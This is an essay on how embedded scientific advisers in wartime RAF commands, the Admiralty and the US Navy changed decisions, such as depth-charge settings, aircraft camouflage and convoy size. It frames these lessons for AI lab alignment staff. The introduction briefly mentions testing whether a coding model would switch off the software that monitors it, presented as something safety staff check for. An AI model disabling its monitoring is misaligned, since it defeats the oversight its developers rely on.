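# How embedded technical advisers change decisions in high-stakes projects, and what this means for alignment staff in AI labs

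## What embedded technical advisers do and how their influence can be judged

An embedded technical adviser is a specialist who works inside an organisation, studies its operations and advises its decision-makers, but does not command anyone. The best-known examples are the British scientists who worked in military headquarters during the Second World War and studied how to improve operations, largely from records of past ones. Space agencies, airlines and banks employ people in similar roles, as do the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These companies' alignment staff test whether AI models behave as intended, including when nobody is observing them, and work to improve that behaviour. For example, an engineer might check whether a coding model will switch off the software that monitors it.

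Alignment staff hope to affect the deployment decision, which is a lab's decision to put a model into use, either inside the company or among customers. Letting a new model write the company's own code is a deployment decision, even if no customer ever uses the model. The decision-maker is the person or body that can order, delay, change or cancel the action. A lab may also bind itself in advance through a safety framework, a set of published rules linking a model's measured dangers to required safeguards and to named decision-makers. For example, the rules might bar the lab from releasing to customers a model that can give real help with a biological weapon until the lab has installed certain safeguards and a named executive has signed off.

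An adviser may see a danger before anyone else but have no authority to act on it. Whether such advisers change what their organisations do is as much a historical question as a technical one. Wartime Britain left extensive records for studying it, though they have large gaps.

### The role

Unlike a line manager, an adviser does not give orders or answer for the result. Senior scientists in the Royal Air Force (RAF) held posts from which they could strongly affect operations. But according to the official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), they rarely if ever did more than advise, and staff officers made the decisions. An outside inspector is usually more independent than an adviser, because the organisation does not control the inspector's career, but the inspector sees the work only at intervals. A hired consultant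 works inside the organisation for one job and may leave before anyone knows whether the advice worked.

Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, thought that scientists on short attachments never served a command as well as those who shared its daily life. Fighter Command's experience supports his view. For a short time in 1943, its scientists worked at Garston, near Watford, away from the operations and intelligence branches at headquarters, and the standard of their work soon fell.

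An embedded adviser also has a reporting line, the chain of people through whom the adviser's findings pass and who control the adviser's post, pay and budget. Fighter Command's scientists had a divided reporting line. The Air Ministry kept nominal control of them, but they answered for their work to the commander-in-chief, Sir Sholto Douglas, because he insisted on it. They had no hold power, which is formal authority to stop an action until a stated condition is met. An engineer who must sign off before a rocket may launch has hold power.

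### Where operational research came from

Late in 1934 H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, pointed out that Britain's air raid warning system was primitive. The ministry responded by setting up a committee of scientists led by Henry Tizard, rector of Imperial College, that included the physicist Patrick Blackett. Radar experiments began in May 1935, and by the end of July the equipment could detect a known aircraft at 39 miles.

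After radar picked up an aircraft, somebody had to turn rough and sometimes contradictory readings into directions for a fighter pilot. At Tizard's instigation, a small team of RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, began working on this at Biggin Hill in 1936. Over eighteen months to two years, they developed the interception technique that all of Fighter Command later adopted. At Bawdsey, the radar research station, a team under E. C. Williams studied how to plot and combine reports from the coastal stations. The team also found that RAF personnel who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day over six months read them better than the scientists did.

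The term "operational research" (OR) dates from the air exercises of 1938 and seems to have come from A. P. Rowe of Bawdsey. It means the scientific study of an organisation's operations to advise the people who run them. The following summer, Williams's team watched another exercise at Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, and proved so useful that the commander-in-chief, Sir Hugh Dowding, asked for a permanent section. This section, led by the radio engineer Harold Larnder, became the first Operational Research Section (ORS), a group of scientists attached to a British military command.

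Dowding's request fits the criteria that the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt set after the war. He counted an investigation as OR only if it applied scientific method to current, recent or impending operations, was requested by the people responsible for them, and explicitly aimed to improve similar operations.

Blackett began this work in September 1940, when General Frederick Pile of Anti-Aircraft Command enlisted him as scientific adviser (Copp 1994, *Operation Research and 21 Army Group*). Pile had admitted that anti-aircraft fire was doing badly, and according to the International Churchill Society (2022), the physiologist A. V. Hill introduced the two men. Blackett's team of young scientists, known as "Blackett's Circus", studied where to put guns and how densely to concentrate them. They also had to smooth the imprecise plots of early radar for gunnery computers designed for precise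 visual data.

Blackett moved to Coastal Command in March 1941, the year he wrote his memorandum on scientists at the operational level. Coastal Command had an ORS by June and Bomber Command by September. The Admiralty set up a department under Blackett in January 1942, and a month later the first overseas section was set up in the Middle East. By the end of March 1945, about 200 scientific officers were doing OR in the RAF's commands at home and abroad.

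*The Origins of OR*, a guide by the field's professional society, INFORMS, describes much of the wartime work as gathering data and doing basic statistics, and dates the field's focus on sophisticated mathematics to after the war. A committee of the American National Research Council credits Charles Kittel of Bell Telephone Laboratories with defining the field as "a scientific method for providing executives with a quantitative basis for decisions". By that definition, the scientist provides the analysis and someone else decides, so the quality of the science alone cannot show whether it influenced the decision.

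### From a question to a checked result

Advice has a verifiable effect only if these steps happen in order: someone chooses a question, the advisers obtain data and reach a finding, a decision-maker receives the finding, the decision changes, and someone checks the result.

Fighter Command went through the whole sequence in 1942. German radar gave early warning of British fighters crossing the Channel, an advantage that even much better aircraft would not have cancelled. The ORS therefore examined whether the filter room, where staff combined reports from the radar stations, could guide fighters over France. It concluded that the room's information was too slow and inaccurate and always would be, and proposed a separate radar station for directing fighters. In May, Douglas ordered immediate improvements, and an experimental station was given top priority. It was working at Appledore, in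 Kent, by June, and had begun to control fighter sweeps by the end of the year. Operating the station also revealed its faults, especially how easily the enemy could jam it, so the fighter group in south-east England asked for a new design instead of a copy.

The sequence can break at any point. The same section and psychologists at Cambridge recommended new colours and shapes for the counters on plotting tables. Fighter Command accepted the change in principle but never made it, because it held so many of the old counters. At Coastal Command, no OR scientist was there to present the finding when a meeting chose to develop a 600-pound bomb in place of a depth charge that remained the better weapon.

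One kind of failure is sidelining, in which an adviser keeps an independent view but loses access, an audience or resources. The British army sent an operational research section to Cairo in 1942, and the scientists proposed to study how well anti-tank guns worked. Copp writes that they learned such a study was possible only in the battle area, where no officer from their headquarters except the commander-in-chief could go.

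An adviser is captured when their work comes to serve the interests or settled views of the people it is meant to test. The RAF's sections felt a pull towards becoming a "sales agency" for the devices of the government's radar laboratory, though according to the Air Ministry history they resisted it. In a Web of Stories interview, the physicist Freeman Dyson accused Dickins, his wartime chief at Bomber Command, of never telling its commander, Harris, anything Harris did not want to hear. Capture is harder to spot from outside than sidelining, where the adviser visibly changes nothing. A captured adviser may attend every meeting and have every recommendation accepted, because they recommend only what the commander already meant to do.

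### Telling influence from coincidence

Accepted advice is therefore weak evidence that the adviser changed the decision. A stronger case needs a plan written before the advice was given, a later change to that plan, and no other cause that explains the change equally well.

In the late summer of 1940, Fighter Command asked its scientists to examine the radar chain, which mass raids had at times saturated. They tested the operators, tellers and plotters to find the weakest links, and among other reforms they recommended dividing the central filter room's work among regional groups. The RAF did this, but it had started before the report came out. Stations in the far north of Scotland were already operating separately, and Plymouth had had its own filter room since June. The scientists' advice may have mattered only for the stretch from Aberdeen to the Isle of Wight, which, according to the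 Air Ministry history, "might" have stayed a single unit without their persuasion. Their influence is clearer in a smaller proposal from the same report. They sketched a new operations console for radar stations, and the first was ready for trial in Kent before the end of the year.

Advisers' contribution to an improvement can be hard to isolate when other changes happened at the same time. The share of combats in which the command's fighters destroyed the enemy aircraft rose from 15 per cent in 1942 to 50 per cent in 1944. Over those years the ORS analysed thousands of combat films and produced training films. But a new gyroscopic gunsight and a better training programme also arrived in that period, and the history gives the RAF's Training Branch much of the credit.

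The most famous claim for early OR concerns May 1940. In the popular version, the French asked for ten more fighter squadrons, Larnder drew graphs overnight showing how quickly Fighter Command would shrink, and Dowding used the graphs to persuade Churchill to keep the squadrons at home, where they won the Battle of Britain.

The documents support a more modest claim. Dowding had objected before there was any graph. In July 1939 he wrote that a plan to earmark six more squadrons for France would gravely imperil the air defence of Britain. The Air Ministry history mentions "a few rough calculations", made at his request, which he "presumably used". That is consistent with HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter of the official history of home defence, in which Dowding tells the War Cabinet on 15 May 1940 that at the current rate of loss the supply of Hurricanes would soon run out. The Cabinet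 decided against sending the ten squadrons. In his own dispatch, as printed in The Gazette, Dowding recalls resources "slipping away like sand in an hour-glass" and his request to state his case in person. However, in his introduction to Dowding and Cox's *Battle of Britain Despatch*, the historian Sebastian Cox points out that, according to the minutes, Sir Cyril Newall, the professional head of the RAF, did most of the talking. Cox doubts that Dowding would have prevailed if Newall had opposed him.

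The decision did not last either. On 16 May, as the news from France worsened, the Cabinet agreed to send eight half-squadrons, and Churchill, by then in Paris, asked for six full squadrons as well. That night his colleagues agreed on a compromise in which six Hurricane squadrons would gather in Kent. Three would fly to France each morning, and the other three would relieve them at midday. HyperWar shows that practical limits explain much of this compromise. Only six Hurricane squadrons at home were still intact, and the available French airfields could take no more than three extra squadrons at a time.

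Also on 16 May, Dowding (1940), in *Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding’s “No more fighters to France” letter*, asked the ministry to set a minimum number of squadrons for home defence and to send no more fighters abroad once the force had fallen to that number. Three days later Churchill ruled that no more squadrons would leave. The request was made in writing and considered at the top, and the decision matched it. This is better evidence of influence than the calculations, but of Dowding's influence rather than Larnder's, and the German advance to the Somme had meanwhile given Churchill another reason to keep fighters at home. Larnder's arithmetic probably strengthened an argument that Dowding would have made anyway.

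The changes made in those few days also varied greatly in size. The refusal of 15 May delayed reinforcement by only one day. The shuttle from Kent narrowed the scope of the help, and only the ruling of 19 May cancelled further reinforcement. Most of what the sections achieved was smaller still, a change to a setting. For example, Fighter Command's scientists had to press headquarters to allow each radar station an hour of maintenance a day, arguing that a planned gap in cover would prevent enough random failures to be worth it. Similarly, saying that a safety finding "changed the decision" at an AI lab could mean that the lab adjusted a filter, shipped a month late, released a model to fewer customers or dropped the release.

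### Weaknesses of the record

Much of the evidence comes from the advisers themselves. According to its preface, the Air Ministry history is based mainly on accounts the sections wrote after the war, and INFORMS knows of no other history of OR at Fighter Command. The society's reading list includes many memoirs. Dyson's verdict on Dickins is also a recollection, and a hostile one. Harris called fighting a modern war without an ORS "unthinkable", but a commander might say that whether his section corrected him or flattered him.

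Adopted advice is also better documented than ignored advice. Ideas that the RAF adopted survive in orders, manuals and equipment, while advice that it ignored survives, if at all, in a file copy. The army's section in Italy wrote fifteen reports, twelve of them on artillery fire, and Copp found that it had no way to impress the results on local commanders. One useful exception is a memo from Fighter Command's scientists to the chief signals officer, which set out the weaknesses of a radio system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The RAF brought the system into service anyway, and the predictions came true. The memo is good evidence that the scientists judged well but that this was not enough to change the decision.

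Secrecy delays the correction of misleading accounts and can prevent it. Dowding finished his dispatch in the summer of 1941, but the public could not read it until September 1946. It gives the impression that he alone talked the War Cabinet out of sending more fighters. Cox could correct this only because the Cabinet had kept minutes and historians could eventually see them.

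## Access to operations and data

RAF Coastal Command patrolled the sea to protect shipping, mainly from German submarines (U-boats). In the first half of 1941, its crews found and attacked U-boats but almost never sank one. E. J. Williams, a physicist in the command's new ORS (not the E. C. Williams who had worked at Bawdsey), found much of the reason in the command's attack reports. The RAF generally kept such reports secret from the laboratories that developed its weapons, so a scientist outside the command would not have had this evidence.

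### A small section at headquarters

Scientists first came to Coastal Command to help with equipment. In the autumn of 1940 the government's radar laboratory lent it J. C. Kendrew, who mainly taught squadrons to use a new airborne radar for finding ships and surfaced submarines. Blackett's ORS, formed the following year, worked at the command's headquarters at Northwood, near London. According to Lancaster University, it had sixteen members on average and never more than twenty-five.

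The scientists could use whatever reached the operations room, including signals, charts of aircraft tracks, combat reports and weather records. They also designed a form for crews to report each sortie, and copied the answers onto punched cards that they could sort to answer a particular question. Headquarters gave them every photograph of an attack on a U-boat to measure. The senior naval officer on the staff separately analysed interviews with crews, and he and the section both found that attacks along the U-boat's track did the most damage.

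Members of the section also spent time at the airfields. One of them specialised in how crews kept a look-out. He toured the stations to teach regular scanning, pressed headquarters for clearer windows and windscreen wipers, and invented a support that took the weight of binoculars off the user's arms.

Formally, the commander-in-chief decided what the section studied. But Larnder, who moved from Fighter Command to lead it at the end of 1942, wrote in a paper on its reports that it should also report when it felt it ought to, even if nobody had asked. In practice, questions came from both the staff and the scientists. The staff asked for a study of how weather affected flying, while the work on failed attacks seems to have started with the scientists. The historian Colin Baxter writes that Williams turned to failed attacks as soon as he arrived.

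### Blackett's memorandum

In September 1941 Blackett explained this way of working to senior staff at the Admiralty. In notes based on the talk, *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941), he argued that an ORS should be an integral part of a command and work in or near the operations rooms. The records could not leave for reasons of secrecy, so the scientists had to go to them. The ablest officers were too busy running operations to do detailed analysis, and few had training in probability. Even collecting the figures was very valuable, because operational staffs often did not know what they were achieving.

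The memorandum, which the Air Ministry history reprints, includes a problem that shows why Blackett wanted scientists for this. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B. In operations over some period, A has two successes and B has four. These six successes are too few to show that the department was wrong. If crews used the two weapons equally often and A really was 50 per cent better, each success would have a 60 per cent chance of coming from A, and A would still get two or fewer of the six about 18 per cent of the time. Blackett used the Poisson distribution for such cases. If a target receives m hits on average in a given time, the chance of exactly x hits is e<sup>−m</sup>m<sup>x</sup>/x!, provided the hits occur independently and at a steady rate.

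Blackett wanted access to future operations as well as records of past ones. Commands put new devices into service almost untested, so he proposed treating the first few months of use as a continuation of the trials. Controllers and scientists could also arrange some operations to settle a doubtful point. The scientists would in turn tell the staff what was technically possible and tell the laboratories what happened in combat. He thought a good deal of effort had gone to waste because commands asked for equipment without such discussions.

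The talk and the paper led to Blackett's move to the Admiralty, where his work would include the size of convoys.

### The depth-charge calculation

A depth charge explodes at a preset depth and does not have to touch the submarine. Early in the war, aircraft usually carried charges set for 100 or 150 feet. According to Lancaster University, planners chose these settings by estimating how far a U-boat could dive between seeing the aircraft and the explosion.

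Williams compared this assumption with the attack reports. By Baxter's account, he had reports of 215 attacks up to May 1941, of which only two had sunk a U-boat. Another 2.5 per cent had probably sunk their target, and 15 per cent had done some damage. But in about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than fifteen seconds.

Crews had a real chance of hitting U-boats at or just below the surface. A U-boat that had been under water for longer might be at the right depth for the charge, but it had had time to turn, so the crew no longer knew where to aim. Williams estimated that a U-boat at or just below the surface was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for more than fifteen seconds. On that estimate, the 40 per cent of attacks made against shallow targets offered more than six times as many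 potential kills as the other 60 per cent.

Setting depth charges to explode at 100 feet wasted nearly all of the attacks. The standard 250-pound charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet. Even with a 20-foot radius, a charge exploding at 100 feet covered only depths from 80 to 120 feet, and the hull of a surfaced U-boat reached down only about 15 feet. A charge exploding at 25 feet covered depths from 5 to 45 feet, and at the depth of the keel it could still kill up to about 17 feet to either side. Williams therefore recommended a setting of 25 feet and a smaller gap between the charges, which crews dropped in a row. He predicted that these changes would raise kills from 1 or 2 per cent of attacks to between 10 and 20 per cent.

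In the summer of 1941 the Admiralty's anti-submarine committee accepted the report and changed the setting to 50 feet as a first step, because no detonator yet worked at 25 feet. One became available in July 1942, and by then squadrons were also receiving charges filled with Torpex, an explosive about 50 per cent more powerful under water than the old filling. The section had also pressed for Torpex. A charge's lethal volume grows with the cube of its lethal radius, so a radius one-fifth larger would raise the chance of a kill by about three-quarters.

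The results improved, but by less than Williams had predicted. In 1942 Sir Philip Joubert, the commander-in-chief, put the success rate at 6 per cent and complained that he had been led to hope for at least 20. The rate was 7 per cent at the end of the year.

Popular accounts make the gain sound much more precise. The National Research Council's *Operations Research* reports that the change of depth promised a fivefold increase in effectiveness, and that "this increase was obtained". According to HistoryNet, American aircraft became five times as lethal "instantly" when their depth setting changed from 75 feet to 25. Blackett recalled after the war that captured U-boat crews suspected the British of using a new explosive, when only the depth setting had changed. Baxter points out that the crews were right, because Torpex, a new explosive, had arrived at almost the same time.

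A rise from about 1 per cent to 6 or 7 per cent fits the fivefold claim, but the starting figure is uncertain because it rests on only two sinkings in 215 attacks. Assuming a Poisson distribution, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.4 per cent. The British figures also combine the effects of the new depth setting, the new explosive and better-camouflaged aircraft. Joubert thought the new setting had probably helped at least as much as the new explosive, Torpex. Given the geometry, shallower charges almost certainly killed more U-boats, but nobody measured how many more. The much larger rise that followed, to about 40 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats in 1944, owed a lot to better aiming and training.

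### White aircraft

A more lethal depth charge was no use if the U-boat dived before the aircraft arrived. In April 1941, Blackett visited the navy's command centre in Liverpool and saw a wall chart of known U-boat positions. According to HistoryNet, he used the hours that aircraft had flown and the time that U-boats spent on the surface to calculate, on the back of an envelope, that crews should have been seeing four times as many U-boats as they were.

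Williams later turned this kind of estimate into a formula. The expected number of sightings is the area searched times the density of surfaced U-boats, and the area searched is the aircraft's speed times the hours flown times the width of sea the crew effectively covers. If a crew detected every U-boat within a distance R on both sides, that width would be 2R. The real width was smaller because look-outs missed some U-boats and others dived before they were seen, and the shortfall measured how inefficient the search was. The formula needed data from two services. Coastal Command knew its flying hours and sightings, while the Admiralty could estimate the density of U-boats from radio direction-finding and other information.

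The sighting reports helped explain the shortfall. In nearly 40 per cent of sightings up to May 1941, the U-boat was already diving when the crew first saw it. In another 20 per cent, only the periscope was showing. So at least 60 per cent of the U-boats had seen the aircraft first, not counting those that had dived unnoticed.

Many of the aircraft were bombers with black undersides, which hid them from searchlights at night. Over the Atlantic by day, a U-boat's look-out usually saw them against bright cloud. The only light on an aircraft's underside came up from the sea, at about a twentieth of the brightness of the sky. Even a perfectly white aircraft would therefore look dark, but a black one looked darker and could be seen from farther away. By the end of 1941 the command had adopted white undersides and sides for most work over the sea.

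HistoryNet credits Blackett with discovering the camouflage problem after weeks of investigation. The Air Ministry history gives the ORS a smaller role. Coastal Command had already tried to improve its camouflage before the ORS existed, and in the spring of 1941 one of its groups had asked to paint its aircraft light blue underneath. The scientists encouraged these experiments and supplied figures showing how much camouflage mattered.

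Estimates of the paint's benefit vary widely. Timothy Walton, an independent scholar, reports a 20 per cent improvement in finding U-boats before they submerged, but adds that worse training of U-boat crews may explain part of it. HistoryNet reports that the share of surfaced U-boats escaping detection fell from more than two-thirds to as little as 10 per cent, but only in the best conditions. Walton's figure is the safer guide to the paint's effect on an ordinary patrol.

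### Planned flying and maintenance

Coastal Command had too few suitable aircraft and asked the section how to reduce maintenance so that they could fly more. Cecil Gordon, a geneticist, led the work. His answer contradicted the established ideas that a squadron should keep as many aircraft as possible ready to fly and that the size of its ground crew should depend on how many aircraft it had.

A report of November 1942 argued that maintenance work depends on hours flown. A squadron flying 1,752 hours a month needs about twice as much maintenance as one flying 876, even if both have the same number of aircraft. Having many aircraft ready could therefore be a bad sign, because aircraft that are ready but not flying create no work for the mechanics. A squadron flies the most when its mechanics are fully occupied, which means that some aircraft will always be out of service.

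The command let the scientists test this on a working unit, No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers on anti-submarine patrols. The section wrote the flying plan. The squadron flew whenever the weather allowed, adding one more sortie each flying day until there was always an aircraft waiting for a mechanic. An observer recorded the state of each aircraft every half-hour. The scientists also tracked the ground crew's time, to see whether a shortage in one trade was holding up the others.

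In three of the trial's five months, the squadron beat its own previous record for flying per aircraft by 61 per cent and the best average of any squadron by 79 per cent, with hardly any change to the maintenance organisation. HistoryNet's claim that the method doubled each aircraft's flying hours goes beyond these figures. The figures are the strongest measurement of the three cases because the section changed one main thing and recorded the result. However, the section compared the squadron with past records, not with a similar squadron flying the old way in the same months. Good weather, or extra effort by people who knew they were being watched, might explain some of the gain.

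Gordon could not have done this from reports alone, because he needed permission to decide when a squadron flew. The people he dealt with did not always welcome him. One base commander greeted his colleague T. E. Easterfield with "Another of these scientists! What the hell can they find to do?" The command still adopted the method, and the largest group in the section eventually worked on it.

### Morse's group in the US Navy

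The US Navy copied the British arrangement and then extended it. In March 1942 Captain Wilder Baker, who ran a small anti-submarine unit in Boston, wrote a letter asking for civilian analysts. His unit could not tell the fleet's commander how many hours aircraft had patrolled or how many submarines they had attacked. He had British analyses but was reluctant to rely on conclusions he could not check against data. His letter quoted Blackett's memorandum at length, including its advice that analysts should spend part of their time with aircrews and sometimes fly with them.

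MIT physicist Philip Morse set up the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group that April. At their first meeting with the navy, officers showed the scientists a room full of reports on submarine actions, real or imagined. According to HistoryNet, Morse thought they were meant to study the reports quietly and occasionally make a pronouncement. Instead they spent a week calculating how many U-boats the aircraft should have sighted, and decided to believe the theory when the reports did not match it.

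Morse lobbied for permission to visit the air units, where his team found that crews had taken little care over their reports. One pilot told them, "I didn't think anyone ever read those damned reports." The analysts then explained to the crews which details mattered.

In June 1942 two members of the group went to the New York headquarters that controlled anti-submarine operations off the east coast, and one went to its counterpart in Miami. They saw detailed operational records and helped plan new operations. Others later worked in Newfoundland, Trinidad, Brazil, Casablanca and London. According to the Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945), such fieldwork took more than half of the group's effort in its first year and more than a third over the whole war. The group had an interest in praising the arrangement, since the navy was then moving it to a peacetime contract, but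 the orders attached to the report show how the navy controlled the arrangement.

A July 1943 order placed the group under the Tenth Fleet, the headquarters division that ran the anti-submarine war. All the group's work had to go through that command, partly for security and partly to stop unchecked information from spreading. Members could still exchange office memoranda, but only on subjects the Tenth Fleet had approved for investigation. The group could pass information to research laboratories only with the fleet commander's authorisation.

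The rules loosened in October 1944, when the group moved to another division of the navy's headquarters and began to cover all naval warfare. Other divisions and fleets could now ask for its help, and its central office could start studies without a formal request. But the head of the new division decided which work came first and who received the central office's reports. A team on loan to a fleet worked under that fleet, which also controlled the team's reports. The team could still consult the central office on scientific questions.

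Morse's group had to collect data from many headquarters, while Coastal Command's section served only one. Members rotated between Washington and field postings. One person recently back from the field sent those still there news of developments and passed their results to the right offices of the Navy Department. Members in London collected British reports, while an office in Washington received about 1,600 reports of all kinds a month and kept around 600. Staff recorded sightings, attacks and sinkings on punched cards so that analysts could compare actions from the whole Atlantic. Pooling these records mattered because a typical patrol crew might attack one submarine in the entire war, and no crew or base could learn much from its own experience.

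### How access fails

Some of the most important data never reached the analysts. Allied codebreakers read many of the U-boats' radio messages, and commanders used this information to choose where to search. Because the codebreaking was secret, an analyst could credit a search pattern or a radar set with sightings that really came from decrypted messages, without anyone noticing that data was missing. The group's successor, the Operations Evaluation Group, took up the problem in *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*. Its director, Jacinto Steinhardt, recommended carefully reconsidering earlier conclusions that had not taken decrypted messages into account.

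Secrecy can also protect a command from embarrassment. Dyson told Web of Stories that Bomber Command's secrecy was meant mostly to keep information from critics like Blackett, not from the Germans. Even Larnder, who encouraged blunt criticism inside Coastal Command, expected a different version for outsiders. If a study showed how best to use some equipment but also that the command had been using it badly, the scientists were to rewrite the report so that other commands could learn the best use but not the mistakes. Outside readers would not know what was missing, and neither would an outside reviewer who depends on an AI lab for information.

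Other information is wrong or incomplete before it reaches headquarters. Coastal Command's crews reported errors of about 20 yards along their line of flight and 10 yards across it. The air staff believed them, so when kills stayed low in 1942, they blamed the weapon. Photographs of the attacks showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight and about half that across it. Crews were instructed to aim ahead of the U-boat to allow for its movement, but they overcorrected, and the middle of the stick of depth charges landed about 60 yards too far forward.

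The photographs also changed the scientists' advice. Williams had wanted a smaller gap between charges, but with errors this large, a longer line of charges had a better chance of crossing the U-boat. In March 1943 the command accepted a recommendation to widen the gap from 36 feet to 100. The section calculated that this would raise kills from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks. The new evidence was incomplete, because that summer only about a quarter of attacks produced photographs good enough to measure.

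Sometimes nobody records the event. When the section studied the effect of weather, it found that groups did not order sorties they expected bad weather to prevent. These made up about 5 per cent of the flights the command wanted, but were missing from the count of cancellations. The command then told its groups to schedule every sortie they wanted, whatever the forecast, and to record why any did not take place. The fuller figures showed that the command was losing about a quarter of its planned effort.

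Good data will not help much if the client alone decides what the advisers may ask. If Gordon had kept strictly to the request to reduce maintenance, he might have looked for checks to skip and never questioned how squadrons planned their flying. A steady flow of small requests can also limit advisers' research. Fighter Command's section took on so much routine statistical work that it had to expand, and according to the Air Ministry history it tended to lose its best research qualities. Coastal Command's section avoided this by giving the routine work to a separate statistical office.

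Advisers can also arrive too late. The ORS at the RAF's Middle East headquarters reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein, when the most intense period of air operations in the desert campaign was over. At Coastal Command, Joubert asked for a much larger anti-submarine bomb a month before his squadrons received their first Torpex charges, and months before photographs showed that the problem was aim. The resulting 600-pound bomb went ahead after the meeting that no scientist from the section attended. By the end of the war, the command had dropped 97 of these bombs and 5,790 of the Torpex depth charges that Joubert had wanted to replace.

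## How a finding wins the decision-maker's belief

Williams's advice on depth charges only required the Admiralty to change a fuse setting. In the winter of 1942–43, Blackett asked it to give up its officers' belief that large convoys (groups of merchant ships escorted by warships) were more dangerous than small ones. His team concluded that large convoys were much safer, but needed weeks of argument to persuade the Admiralty.

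The officers had reason to be cautious. If an admiral sent a hundred ships across the Atlantic together and U-boats got in among them, he, not the scientists, would answer for the losses. He also had to take much of the analysis on trust.

### The convoy-size study

The Admiralty considered about forty merchant ships the best size for a convoy and did not allow more than sixty. Its rule of thumb was to provide three escorting warships, plus one for every ten merchant ships. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website that quotes Blackett at length, nobody seemed to know where the rule had come from.

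Blackett noticed that this rule contradicted the preference for small convoys. It gave five escorts to a convoy of twenty ships and nine to a convoy of sixty. Suppose the rule was right and made the two equally safe. Three convoys of twenty would have fifteen escorts between them. If they sailed as one convoy, they would need only nine to be as safe as before, leaving six to spare.

After U-boats sank a crippling number of ships in the autumn of 1942, the Admiralty needed remedies that did not require more aircraft. Blackett's team went through two years of convoy records. Convoys of fewer than forty ships averaged thirty-two and lost 2.5 per cent of them. Larger convoys averaged fifty-four and lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 of a ship from each small convoy and 0.6 from each large one. If large convoys had also lost 0.8 of a ship each, their loss rate would have been about 1.5 per cent,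 so stronger escorts or luck may explain the difference between 1.5 and 1.1 per cent.

Blackett expected resistance, so his team spent several weeks looking for the reason behind the figures, partly in the accounts of captured U-boat crews. They broke down a merchant ship's risk from a U-boat like this:

risk to each ship = s × p × k ÷ N

Here s is the chance that the U-boat sights the convoy, p is the chance that it then gets past the escorts, k is the number of ships it sinks once inside, and N is the number of merchant ships. The team found that s was nearly the same for large and small convoys. The number sunk, k, was also nearly the same, because even a small convoy had more ships than a U-boat could attack. The chance p depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter.

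A convoy's perimeter grows more slowly than its number of ships. If each ship takes up an area a, a square convoy of N ships covers an area of Na and has a perimeter of 4√(Na). A convoy with four times as many ships therefore has only twice the perimeter, and needs only twice as many escorts to keep the same spacing between escorts.

For example, eighty merchant ships with twenty escorts can sail as four convoys of twenty ships with five escorts each, or as one convoy. If U-boats have an even chance of finding any convoy and sink two ships from each small convoy they find, the four small convoys will lose four ships on average, or 5 per cent. Ten escorts can guard the single large convoy just as closely, so it will lose one ship on average, or 1.25 per cent. The other ten escorts are then free for other work. If they stay, they double the density of escorts around the perimeter. *The Strength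 of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025), which gives an account of this argument, assumes that this halves a U-boat's chance of getting through, so the large convoy loses half a ship on average.

American naval analysts found the same pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* covers 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost about one ship each on average, and so did convoys of 50 to 69. The large convoys had hardly any more escorts than the small ones, so a stronger escort cannot explain why their ships were safer. The analysts also explained why k stays roughly constant. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards to the side of a convoy, can cross only three or four columns of ships, however many the convoy has.

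The rule does not hold for very small convoys. American submarines sank an average of 0.23 ships when they met a Japanese ship sailing alone, but about one ship from a convoy of ten. U-boats could also see a large convoy from somewhat farther away, mainly because at least one of its ships was usually making smoke. The analysts estimated that the distance grew with the cube root of the number of ships. If the chance of a sighting grew in the same way, the large convoy in the example above would lose 1.6 ships instead of one, which is still less than half of what the four small convoys would lose.

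They then compared three ways of using the same resources. In each, ten merchant ships and one escort became available every day, and aircraft could spend twelve hours a day with convoys. Larger convoys would sail less often, so each could have more protection.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Escorts | Hours of air cover a day | Risk to each ship, relative to a 30-ship convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 6 | 1.00 |
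| 60 | 6 | 12 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 9 | 18 | 0.09 |

The last column depends on rough curves for the value of escorts and aircraft, and the aircraft curve was largely guesswork. The direction of the difference is much more certain than its tenfold size.

### Objections and delay

*Blackett's War*, McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, suggests that officers were still reluctant to concentrate so many ships in one convoy, an instinct that had earlier led people to oppose convoys altogether. They also had practical objections. Merchant ships in convoy kept radio silence and passed visual signals from ship to ship, which worked badly in a large formation. Large convoys were also harder to turn, and more ships might fall behind, where U-boats could pick them off. The American analysts found little sign that larger convoys had more stragglers, probably because most stragglers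 had engine trouble, which is unrelated to convoy size.

They took crowded ports more seriously. Suppose a ship spends ten days at sea and fifteen in port, and larger convoys raise its time in port to twenty days. Each round trip then takes thirty days instead of twenty-five, so the fleet carries a sixth less cargo. Larger convoys would have to save a great many ships to make up for that.

Another objection could not be settled from the loss records, because it concerned what the Germans might do in future. The case for large convoys assumed that U-boats would slip past the escorts and pick out individual ships. In September 1940 the Admiralty's anti-submarine staff had considered what would happen if U-boats stayed outside and fired salvos into the whole convoy. From the side, a convoy four times as large looks twice as dense, so each torpedo is about twice as likely to hit a ship. Lloyd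 and colleagues simulated such an attack on convoy SC107, which lost fifteen ships in the autumn of 1942. The actual losses were 1.07 ships for each U-boat present, compared with 1.81 in the simulation. The Germans never adopted the tactic, so the advice turned out well, but it depended partly on how the U-boats chose to attack.

Blackett tested his own belief by asking himself what size of convoy he would want his children to sail in if they had to cross to America. He finalised his recommendation only after considering this. According to McCue, another analyst worked out the geometry afterwards. After what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic.

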